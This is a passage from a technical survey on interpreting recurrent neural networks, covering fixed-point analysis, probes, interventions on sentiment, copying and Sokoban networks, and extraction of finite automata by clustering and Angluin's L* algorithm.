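Feature learning means that training reshapes the network's internal representation instead of relying on the random one it started with. It made the networks' internal dynamics more alike but their behaviour on longer sequences less alike, perhaps because they fitted the training task too closely. So similar dynamics on the training task do not guarantee similar behaviour beyond it. In the parity study, by contrast, small starting weights, which also tend to strengthen feature learning, led to perfect generalization.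 Parity may be different because it has an exact finite solution that the network's states can merge into.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

When networks trained from different seeds all reach the same solution, the cause may be the training method rather than the task. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three memory and integration tasks, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On each task, all 40 reached essentially the same solution.

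They then trained another network with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one. The penalty measures how well a linear formula can reconstruct the ordinary network's activity from the new network's activity. It leaves out the activity that directly drives the output, since any two networks that solve the task must have that in common. They trained a third network the same way, this time requiring it to differ from both of the first two.

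These alternative networks stored information in changing, often oscillating patterns instead of holding it at fixed points. Under the training conditions, they usually did worse than the ordinary networks. But one did moderately better on the flip-flop and on the integration task when the inputs were very noisy. On a task that required remembering an angle, an alternative network did clearly better when the noise was high and the memory period long, but clearly worse when the memory period was short.

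The comparison used only two alternative networks per task across many test conditions, so some of these gains may be due to chance. It still shows that the tasks have solutions that 40 ordinary runs did not find. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a solution is the only one, or that it is the best one for unfamiliar inputs.

### Judging a run

For a task with a known correct answer, such as parity, these results suggest the following checks:

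1. Measure accuracy at several lengths beyond the training length. Include extreme inputs, such as a 1 followed by thousands of 0s, as well as random strings.
2. Count the distinct hidden states after all strings of a given length, then increase the length. In a tree the count doubles with each added symbol, while in a finite automaton it levels off. The hand-built network at w = 0.9 has 128 different states after the 128 strings of length 7, even though it answers all of them correctly. At w = 1 it has two.
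3. Repeat the count with a smaller tolerance, and run the network from two nearby states on the same long input. If the states move together, small errors die out. If they stay apart or separate, errors can build up.
4. Repeat the length tests on weights saved at different points in training. Stopping as soon as the training loss reaches zero may leave the network with its tree, while training for longer may damage a rule it has already learned.
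5. Train several more seeds, and try more data and smaller starting weights. If small changes of this kind alter the result, the run may be close to the boundary between fitting and generalizing.

Training with additional seeds tests the training recipe rather than any one network. If five runs all generalize, the recipe could still fail up to 45% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 successful runs, that limit falls to 14%. Comparing networks trained from different seeds can also reveal errors when nobody knows the correct answers, because if two networks answer the same question differently, at least one of them is wrong. This check misses errors that both networks make, since they may agree on a wrong answer.

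### Tasks without a small automaton

Parity is an unusually favourable case. It needs only two states, and any two strings with the same parity have the same correct outputs whatever input follows, so their states can safely merge. Most real data contain few pairs of strings like this. A network needs different states after reading "my sister lives in Leeds" and "my sister lives in York", because a later sentence may depend on the city.

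The number of states that a task requires can grow very quickly. A network that has to repeat back any string of 100 bits needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, because no two strings have the same correct continuation. For such a task, a state count that keeps doubling does not mean that the network has failed to learn the rule. Van Rossem and Saxe also note that an automaton may be an incomplete description of a network trained on complex or continuous data. Testing on longer sequences and comparing seeds still work for these tasks, but they only provide evidence about the inputs tested.

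## Reading what the hidden state holds

To predict what a network will do on untested inputs, an analyst needs to know how it computes its answers. A single weight reveals little about this, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour.

*Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) explains that the order of the units in a simple recurrent network is arbitrary, provided that the rows and columns of the recurrent weight matrix follow the same order. A network with 128 tanh units has 128! possible orders, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵.

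The signs are arbitrary too. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing every weight into a unit reverses the unit's value, and reversing every weight out of it cancels the change. For example, these two one-unit networks always give the same output:

h' = tanh(0.5h + x), output 2h'

h' = tanh(0.5h − x), output −2h'

The weight 0.5 leads both out of the unit and back into it, so its sign flips twice and is unchanged. If h starts at 0 and the input is 1, the first network stores 0.76 and the second stores −0.76, but both output 1.52. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry for layered networks, and *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) notes both symmetries for recurrent ones. Together, the two symmetries give the 128-unit network about 10²⁵⁴ versions with identical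 behaviour. With ReLU units, the sign change does not preserve behaviour, but doubling every weight into a unit and halving every weight out of it does.

Some larger changes to the weights don't affect performance on one task but ruin it on another. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, trained tanh networks to replay a sequence of eight symbols, then split the recurrent matrix into separate blocks and the one-way connections between them. In one 72-unit network, deleting one group of connections left replay accuracy at 100%, while deleting another reduced it to about 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The connections this network could do without were the ones that mattered most in networks trained to add up evidence.

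### From recorded states to a tested explanation

Analysts therefore usually study the hidden states and how they move. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this practice back to 1991, when Elman looked for the main directions of variation in the hidden states of a network reading sentences. By 2015, researchers were inspecting individual units by hand and finding some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A full analysis now has five steps:

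1. Record the hidden states on many inputs.
2. Find the few directions in which those states vary most.
3. Fit a probe, a simple formula that reads a chosen quantity off the state.
4. Find fixed points, and approximate the update rule near them by a linear one.
5. Change the state while the network runs, and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

Recordings contain only the states that the chosen inputs produce. In the three-unit network that predicts a hundred a's and then stops, two units stay at 0 for the first 99 steps, so a recording of only those steps doesn't show what the two units do.

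The second step usually uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, then the next greatest at right angles to it, and so on. PCA shows how many dimensions the network mostly uses, but a direction with little variance can still control the output. Suppose a state has two entries, 10a and 0.1b, where a and b are each 1 or −1 at random, and the output depends only on b. The first component accounts for 99.99% of the variance but has no effect on the output.

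A probe can find information in the state that the network may never use. Suppose the hand-built parity network at w = 1 had a second unit that copied the latest input symbol and had no outgoing weights. A probe could read the symbol off this unit perfectly, but changing the unit's value wouldn't affect anything the network does. A probe can also miss information the network uses. If two entries hold one bit each and the network's answer depends on whether they differ, no linear formula gets all four combinations right. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but they stress that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from finding it there.

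To find fixed points, a program holds the input constant and measures how far one step would move the state:

q(h) = ½ × (length of f(h, x) − h)²

It then adjusts h, leaving the weights alone, until q is as close to 0 as possible, and repeats the search from many recorded states. Near a fixed point h\*, the update rule is approximately linear:

hₜ − h\* ≈ J(hₜ₋₁ − h\*) + Bxₜ

Here J contains the derivatives of the step with respect to the old state, B contains those with respect to the input, and xₜ is the input's departure from its constant value. Along a direction in which J multiplies the state by λ, a stored value falls to 37% of its size after 1/|ln |λ|| steps. This is about 9 steps for λ = 0.9, 99 for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

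A small q may only mean slow drift, as in the simpler parity network at w = 0.9999, where h = 1 has a q of 5 × 10⁻⁹ with the input at 0. Fixed points may also exist without training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studied an image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine, whose recurrent part has attracting fixed points. Untrained versions had them as well, so the attraction came from the architecture. Crediting a structure to training therefore requires checking that an untrained network lacks it.

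Intervention is the strongest of the five steps because it tests whether the network uses what the analyst has found. But an edit may change several quantities at once, or it may push the state outside its normal range and break the network for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Analysts guard against both problems by making comparable edits to other units or in other directions, which should not have the same effect.

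### Sentiment classifiers and a line of fixed points

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tried to explain how recurrent networks classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and one other gated design on film reviews, Yelp reviews and single sentences from film reviews. Plots of individual units' activity over time seemed impossible to interpret.

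Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in a trained LSTM's state, whereas an untrained network's states were spread over many more dimensions. As the trained network processed a review, its state started near the middle of this two- or three-dimensional space and moved towards one end or the other. Words such as "amazing" moved it towards a positive classification, words such as "horrible" moved it towards a negative one, and neutral words barely moved it.

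This suggested a line attractor, which is a line of fixed points that draws in nearby states but lets them stay anywhere along it. The position on the line would hold the running total of the evidence. Maheswaranathan and colleagues worked out four things that should then be true:

- The fixed points should form a line in roughly the direction that the output weights read.
- A state near the line should settle onto it quickly and then hardly move.
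- Positive and negative words should push the state in clearly different directions.
- The update rule should carry these pushes over into movement along the line.

The network passed all four tests. A search from recorded states found about 500 approximate fixed points, arranged along a curve that lined up with the output weights. When the input stopped, the state slowed almost to a halt within a few steps. At each fixed point, the slowest-fading direction ran along the curve and had a time constant of about 1,000 words, while the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, 84% of the first word's effect along the slowest-fading direction remains, compared with about 17% along each of the next two.

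Under the linear approximation, the network near the line roughly adds up a score for each word. A word read k steps before the end contributes λᵏ times its push along the line, where λ is almost 1. If "delicious" pushed the state by +0.3 and "mediocre" by −0.2, a review with one of each, in either order, would leave the state near +0.1.

The explanation held on test reviews as well as on the earlier recordings. At each step, the linear approximation gave nearly the same next state as the full network. Predicting a verdict from the words alone would be a harder test, because small errors at each step could add up over a whole review. The evidence also does not show that moving the state along the line changes the verdict.

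A sum of word scores can't handle "not good", because the effect of "not" depends on the words that follow. Maheswaranathan and colleagues limited their account to the slowest direction and acknowledged that other directions probably contribute. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied such words using an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. A GRU trained on this task also had a line of slow points, plus faster-fading patterns of activity linked to each of the two words. For text classifiers with more than two categories, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarizes research in which the attracting states form a triangle rather than a line for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

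Programs do most of the work in these analyses. They find the principal components and the fixed points, and the same code works on many architectures. Researchers still have to recognize the line in a plot and work out what else must be true if it is really there.

### Where fixed points explain little

Fixed points can be the wrong thing to look at when the input never stops changing. A hidden Markov model jumps between a few states at random and, in each state, emits symbols with fixed probabilities. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to imitate such models, with random noise as the only input. The simplest model had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step, and each state nearly always emitted its own symbol.

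Without noise, the network settled to a single fixed point from every starting position, rather than to a different one for each state of the model, as one might expect. Linearizing around that point explained little about the network's normal behaviour, because holding the input at zero had removed the noise that drove it. With noise, the hidden state moved around a closed loop, slowing down in two regions, one for each common symbol, and moving quickly between them.

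Torre and colleagues traced the switching to six units they call kick neurons, three for each direction. In a slow region, the total input to the three that trigger the next switch is well below zero, so ReLU keeps them off. A larger group of units adds up the random noise until it happens to push these three over the threshold. They then drive the state to the other region.

Silencing the kick neurons, or cutting off the noise they receive, trapped the state where it was. Doubling their activity made it overshoot the other region. Similar changes to units outside the circuit left the switching intact. These experiments support the explanation in a way that the single fixed point could not. An observer still cannot predict when a particular switch will happen without the noise values, because the network is supposed to switch at random.

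### How a network decides to stop copying

Networks that generate sequences usually finish by producing a special end token. They are trained to predict it like any other token, and the loss does not specify how they should keep track of when to produce it. Dräger's *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) examines how small networks keep track of this.

The network reads eight symbols from an alphabet of 16, then an instruction to copy the sequence two, three or four times before stopping. After the instruction its input is zero, so the hidden state alone determines what the network does next and when it stops. Dräger trained five tanh networks with 128 units each, which differed only in seed. All five stopped at the right step on every test sequence.

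To find out how the state holds the count, Dräger ran each network twice on the same symbols with different instructions and subtracted one hidden state from the other, so only the count could cause the difference. At each step, the recurrent weights mix this difference across the units, and tanh then scales it in each unit by a factor between 0 and 1. Replacing these factors with averages from other sequences at the same step still gave the right output in 85.9% of cases, but swapping them between units gave the right output in only 1%. The mechanism therefore depends heavily on which factor applies to which unit and only slightly on which symbols the network is copying.

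A network asked for four copies has two left after finishing the second, and a network asked for three has two left after finishing the first. If the state records the work remaining rather than the original instruction, the states in these two cases should match. On average, the distance between such states was 16.5% of the distance between states one copy apart, but at the worst combination of count and position it was 86%.

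The largest differences between hidden states reflect the symbol that the network is producing, so a plain PCA plot does not show the number of steps left. After Dräger subtracted the average state for each symbol, a linear probe using only two directions explained between 73% and 98% of the variation in the number of steps left on new sequences, depending on the seed. For each network, the probe beat all 32 random pairs of directions tried.

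The next step was to change the count and leave the network to continue. From 256 sequences, Dräger fitted a formula that turns a state at the start of a copy into the matching state with one copy fewer left:

new h = h + d + M(h − m)

Here m is the average state before the change, d is the average change, and M is a matrix that adjusts the change to the particular state. A program applied this formula once to each new sequence, at the boundary between two copies, and did not touch the network's weights. If the explanation is right, the network should copy the remaining symbols correctly and stop one copy early. The figures are averages over the five networks, in per cent:

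| Change to the state | Stopped at the intended step | Symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted formula | 99.5 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| Average change for the same count and copy | 82.9 | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| Formula fitted to shuffled sequences | 45.6 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Average target state in place of the network's own state | 52.0 | 4.6 | 0 |

In 94.4% of new sequences, the edit ended the output one copy early and left the content intact. The average change alone worked in 72.8% of cases, so most of the change needed to remove a copy is the same for every sequence. When the edit ignores the stored symbols, the network copies them no better than chance (last two rows).

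This prediction about new inputs is more demanding than the one in the sentiment study because it specifies the entire output after an edit. The new sequences still had eight symbols and the usual counts, however. The formula also acts on the whole state at once, so it does not isolate a counter.

The experiment doesn't show what the network counts. Because every sequence has eight symbols, "two copies left, three symbols into the current one" always means the same as "13 steps left". The network may keep two counters or a single countdown, and the edit would work either way. Training on sequences of different lengths would help distinguish these possibilities.

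The result also depends on the seed. Dräger trained five more networks on counts from one to six. One did not learn the task. In two others, the states were organized in the same way and the same edit worked at every count. In the remaining two, the states at high counts still depended heavily on the original instruction. An analyst would have to check a new network before editing it.

Linear networks stop differently. Dräger trained five linear recurrences whose 128 hidden numbers form 64 pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane, and every step rotates it by a fixed angle and scales it by a fixed factor. The change that the count instruction makes to the hidden state therefore rotates in 64 planes at different speeds. While the network is copying, the planes' contributions to the end token's score largely cancel. Near the point where the network should stop, they add up and give the end token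 the highest score.

Three planes are enough to see how this works. Suppose they turn by 22.5°, 45° and 67.5° per step, each contributes the cosine of its angle, and all three angles reach a full turn or a multiple of one at step 16:

| Step | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three contributions | −1 | 0 | 2.0 | 3 |

A threshold of 2.5 would end the output at step 16, although no single plane holds a countdown.

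Rotating each plane by its own random angle should disrupt this timing without destroying the stored symbols, and it did so in all five networks. At least 99.9% of the symbols were still right, but the network stopped at the intended step in only 1.5% to 4.7% of cases. When all the planes turned by the same random angle, which keeps them in step, the network stopped at the intended step in 27% to 32% of cases. Relative timing is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the output weights read each plane in a particular direction.

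In a linear network, an analyst can also change the count by adding a fixed vector to the state. Dräger fitted one such direction per network, using targets of one, two and five copies. Adding different multiples of it to a network instructed to make three copies produced one, two, four or five instead, and the whole output was correct in 91% to 97% of cases. Four was not used in the fitting, and five is more than the network made in training. The method failed at six, so the explanation extends only slightly beyond the training range.

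The fitting took little manual work, and Dräger was the paper's only author. But Dräger had designed the task, and so knew which quantity to look for and could produce pairs of runs that differed only in that quantity. Such pairs don't come ready-made for a network trained on ordinary text.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that learned the game by trial and error over two billion moves. It received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, but nobody gave it a method for planning.

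The network has three LSTM layers, which it runs three times before every move. Unlike in a standard LSTM, the hidden state keeps the shape of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The network computes a square's new value from the old values around it, using small tables of weights called kernels that are the same for every square.

Earlier researchers had fitted probes that could read the network's future moves off the hidden state. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in many channels they could read the plan directly. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

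| Group | Channels | What a high value marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's immediate next move |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

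The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the more distant future. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the first push is done.

To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the information that chosen channels carried over from one move to the next. At each move they set the channel's old value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board. On medium-difficulty levels, doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 others cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the gap, because doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. But the 10.5% drop is not negligible, and the test does not show how much the 21 unlabelled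 channels matter by themselves, because they are only part of the group of 37 others.

A second test edited the channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. The comparison with the older probes shows how a probe can mislead:

| What was edited | Success in changing the move |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels, the last stage before the output | 99.7% |
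| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. The probes could predict the agent's moves, but editing what they had found often failed to change those moves. The agent-movement channels score only 53.2%, partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push boxes.

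Reading the plan was a start, but it did not show how the network makes one. Taufeeque and colleagues could look for the answer in the weights, because they now knew what the channels on either side of each kernel stood for. The process has several parts:

1. Kernels that read the board mark the first few squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Other kernels extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Continuing straight gets more weight than turning.
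3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along a path that has hit a wall, which erases its last part and lets another route take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, the path backwards from a target ran into a wall and the network found another way around it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept a path that led straight through it. They also took moments from 512 levels when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between competing directions.

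The explanation led to the surprising prediction that the network would sometimes choose a longer route over a shorter one. The training reward takes off 0.1 for every move, but the path channels hold no measure of length. The network usually chooses shorter paths because they connect a box with its target sooner. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

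They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That label is debatable, but the experiment does show that the network chooses plans by a criterion that differs from what the reward measures. The two usually agree on ordinary levels, so someone looking only at the network's moves could easily have missed the difference.

### Repairing failures on larger boards

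The same knowledge helped to explain and fix a failure. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards. It can solve some larger ones, but it fails when a box is too far from its target, because the channel values fade as a path grows longer and disappear before its two ends can meet. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant let the paths extend further, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level that it had previously failed to solve.

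The paper is inconsistent about the size of that constant. Its main text gives 1.4, but the appendix says that 1.2 solved the level and that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while the values elsewhere changed chaotically. A rough calculation shows why the right strength might fall in a narrow range. If a path kept 80% of its strength with each added square, a factor of 1.2 would raise this to 96% and a factor of 1.4 to 112%:

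| Factor | Strength after 10 squares | Strength after 30 squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 1.4 | 3.1 | 30 |

The real network is nonlinear, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Even with the factor of 1.2, the fading returned on much larger boards.

The network's final layer also accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so on larger ones a separate probe decoded the moves from the hidden state. On ordinary boards, this probe picks the same move as the original layer 77.9% of the time. The 40 × 40 result is therefore good evidence about the planning in the recurrent layers, but the complete trained network did not solve the level by itself.

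### The labour and the gaps

The Sokoban study took far more human work than the studies of sentiment and stopping. Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect every channel, correct for many channels being shifted by a square or two from the board, and build special levels to isolate each mechanism. They also wrote a simple program to label channels by how well they predict future moves. For the box and agent channels, the program scored 73.7% against the manual labels on F1, a measure that balances missed channels against false ones. It found similar channels in four networks trained from other seeds, which also had similar extension kernels. Automated conversion of a network into code, covered in the next section, is meant to reduce this work further.

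The Sokoban explanation led to correct predictions about both unfamiliar boards and edited plans, including some that nobody would have guessed from the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete. Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, they could not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network selects, even when the best plan stays the same.

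## Extracting an automaton or a program from a trained network

The Sokoban explanation required people to inspect 96 channels by hand. Extraction automates this kind of work. A program builds an automaton or a piece of code meant to behave like the network. Anyone can check a small automaton completely, because its transition table lists everything it can do. The more closely the automaton matches the network, the more this check reveals about the network.

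### Cutting the state space into cells

A network has far too many hidden states to list, so extraction methods treat groups of them as a single state. Suitable groups are difficult to find, but *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 theorem by Casey that explains why they should exist. If a network robustly learns a regular language, meaning a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognize, its hidden states must be organized to match the states of that automaton.

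Omlin and Giles published a simple method in 1996. The analyst divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space into box-shaped cells. A program then explores them:

1. Take the cell that contains the network's starting state, and keep that state as the cell's sample.
2. For each input symbol, apply the update rule once to the sample and note which cell the new state falls in.
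3. If that cell is new, keep the new state as its sample and repeat step 2 from there.
4. Stop when no new cells appear. Each cell becomes a state of the automaton, and its sample determines its output and its transitions.

In the simpler hand-built parity network, two intervals divide the hidden states into one cell below 0.5 and one above. At w = 1, the program keeps 0 and 1 as samples and recovers the two-state table for parity.

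Unfortunately, the program recovers the same table at w = 0.9. From the sample 1, an input of 0 leads to 0.9, which is still in the upper cell, and an input of 1 leads to 0.1, in the lower cell. The program never continues from 0.9, so it does not detect that the stored value drifts down to 0.478 and crosses into the other cell. Any number of intervals from two to nine gives this result, because 0.9 and 1 still share a cell.

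Smaller cells would reveal the drift, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the method on networks with 8 units, where two intervals per unit make 256 cells. With 50 units, there are about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried two intervals per unit on gated networks of 50 units or more in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). The exploration had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states. They still lacked transitions needed to process almost every string of 1,000 symbols.

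### Clustering recorded states

Clustering places the groups where the network's states actually lie. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the following procedure:

1. Run the network on many strings and record every hidden state.
2. Sort the states into K clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each state to the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the average of its states.
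3. For each cluster and input symbol, count which clusters the network moves to next, and keep only the most frequent one.
4. Apply a standard minimization algorithm, which combines states that give the same answers whatever input follows.

The main choice is K. If K is too small, one cluster may contain states that the network treats differently, and the same symbol then seems to lead from that cluster to two different ones. Too large a K does less harm because minimization removes the duplicate states. The majority vote in step 3 is riskier because it discards rare transitions, one of which may lead to an error.

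Researchers usually test extraction on seven small languages that Tomita proposed in 1982. The last column counts the states in the smallest complete automaton:

| Grammar | Strings of 0s and 1s that it accepts | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
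| 6 | The numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 5 |

Wang and colleagues used second-order networks, which multiply every hidden value by every input value. When each symbol has its own input unit, this gives each symbol its own weight matrix, much as an automaton's table has a column for each symbol. They trained ten networks per grammar and extracted an automaton from each network for every K from 3 to 15, giving 130 automata per grammar. On average, 75% of the automata were correct, ranging from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1.

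Some failures on grammar 3 were unavoidable because the training data contained no strings shorter than three symbols. The extracted automata needed a sixth state to reflect this, so extraction could not succeed with K below 6.

### When the automaton is better than the network

The 2017 experiments also produced automata that outperformed their own networks. On grammar 4, after 40 passes through the training data, one network classified all its test strings of up to 15 symbols correctly. On 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols, its accuracy was below 1%, while the automaton extracted from it got every string right. (The table that contains these figures labels them as errors, but the text treats them as accuracies.)

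A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues clustered hidden states recorded on short strings, where the network worked. The automaton continues the short-string behaviour at any length, but the network does not. The automaton is a good program for recognizing grammar 4, but it wrongly predicts what the network does with 200-symbol strings more than 99% of the time.

An incorrect automaton can score better than the network it was extracted from. On grammars 3 and 4, two networks with nine hidden units reached 100% on short test strings, while their automata reached only 93% and 98%. On longer strings, the automata did better than the networks. However, almost all long random strings break these two grammars' rules, so an automaton that rejects too many strings can still score well.

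An extracted automaton needs separate scores for how often it gives the right answer and how often it agrees with the network. Only the agreement score measures how well the automaton describes the network.

### Architecture and grammar complexity

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with several architectures, matched for number of parameters. All reached 100% accuracy on the training data, and the study again performed 130 extractions per grammar on each.

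Every architecture produced some correct automata on grammars 1 to 4 and 7, but only second-order networks and a design that approximates them did so on grammars 5 and 6. The simple networks, LSTMs and GRUs never produced a correct automaton for either of those two.

Grammars 5 and 6 are hard to learn because changing one symbol is typically enough to switch a string between accepted and rejected, so the network has to use every symbol. In grammar 1, by contrast, most rejected strings contain several 0s, so they are easy to tell from accepted ones.

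Extraction produced nearly correct automata much more often than completely correct ones. For grammar 2, automata extracted from simple recurrent networks averaged close to 100% accuracy, but only about 10% of those from the tanh version were completely correct.

The failures of LSTMs and GRUs surprised the researchers, who suggest that a gated network's states may not form clusters far apart in ordinary distance, even though its gates can distinguish those states. Weiss and colleagues used a different method to extract correct automata for both grammars from GRUs, so a GRU can learn both.

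### Learning an automaton by asking questions

L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, builds an automaton without looking at hidden states at all. It relies on a teacher that can answer two kinds of question:

- A membership query gives the teacher a string and asks whether the language contains it. For parity, this means asking whether the number of 1s is odd.
- An equivalence query gives the teacher a complete automaton and asks whether it is right. If it is not, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

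A trained network can answer any membership query, because the program only has to run it on the string. Suppose the teacher is the parity network at w = 0.9. L\* needs five membership queries before it can propose an automaton:

| String | Hidden state | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | even |
| 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | odd |
| 10 | 0.9 | odd |
| 11 | 0.1 | even |

L\* starts with one state, for the empty string, and queries both one-symbol continuations. The answer for 0 matches the answer for the empty string, so L\* provisionally treats them as the same state. The answer for 1 is different, so 1 needs its own state. L\* then queries the continuations of 1. The answer for 10 matches that for 1, and the answer for 11 matches that for the empty string. Both states now have a transition for every symbol, which gives the correct two-state table for parity.

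The next step in L\* is an equivalence query, which tests whether this automaton is equivalent to the network. The two differ because the network gives the wrong parity for 10000000 and 10000001. The teacher would have to find one of these strings, and the network's outputs on five short strings don't help locate them.

### The equivalence check of 2018

The contribution of Weiss and colleagues was a way to search for counterexamples using the network's hidden states. As *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes it, the search involves three machines: the network, the automaton that L\* has proposed, and a rough automaton made by dividing the hidden states into cells. It works as follows:

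1. Put all hidden states in a single cell.
2. Explore the cells much as Omlin and Giles did, and follow the proposed automaton on the same strings.
3. If the network and the proposal disagree about a string, return it as a counterexample.
4. If the same cell goes with two different states of the proposal, find a continuation on which those two states give different answers. Add it to the strings that led to the cell, and run the network on the results. If the network contradicts the proposal, return that string as a counterexample. If the proposal is right, the cell was too big, so split it and start exploring again.
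5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the proposal.

The first split deliberately divides the space into many cells by cutting along the hidden units in which the conflicting states differ most. Ten cuts, the number used in the experiments, can produce up to 1,024 cells. Each later split fits a curved boundary around one state and adds just one cell. The partition therefore becomes finer only where it has proved too coarse for a real string, which avoids the explosion in the number of cells.

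In the check at w = 0.9, the empty string gives a hidden state of 0, which corresponds to "even" in the proposal, and the string 1 gives a hidden state of 1, which corresponds to "odd". Both hidden states are in the same cell, but the empty continuation is enough to distinguish "even" from "odd". The network agrees with the proposal on both strings, so the cell was too big. The program splits it at 0.5, halfway between the two states.

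The second exploration reaches 0 and 1 again, now in separate cells. It then applies the update rule to 1. An input of 0 gives 0.9, in the upper cell, where the proposal also has "odd". An input of 1 gives 0.1, in the lower cell, where the proposal has "even". The program finds no conflicts, and it does not continue from 0.9 or 0.1 because it has already explored their cells. It accepts the automaton without reporting the two errors at length 8.

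In this example, the equivalence check runs only the five strings that L\* had already queried. It would accept the parity automaton for any w above 0.5 and up to 1, including w = 0.6, where the network misclassifies the three-symbol string 100. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the cells and the proposal does not guarantee that the network is equivalent to either.

A network with one hidden unit is an unusually hard case for this method, because the first split can make only two cells. But similar failures happen in practice. In one experiment on an LSTM, the check accepted a two-state automaton when the correct one had five states. That automaton was in a group of three that averaged 93% agreement with their networks on strings of 10 symbols. If the other two agreed perfectly, the two-state one agreed only about 79% of the time.

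Random testing would easily have caught the fault at w = 0.9, because the network is wrong on about half of all random strings of 100 symbols. Testing some long random strings is therefore sensible even after the check accepts.

### What a counterexample does to the automaton

Suppose such a test gives L\* the string 10000000, which the network classifies as even. The two-state automaton then has to grow. At w = 0.9, the network classifies the strings 1, 10, 100 and so on, up to a 1 with six 0s, as odd, but each needs a different number of further 0s to become even, so no two can share a state. Any automaton that copies this network therefore needs at least eight states, seven for these strings and at least one for "even".

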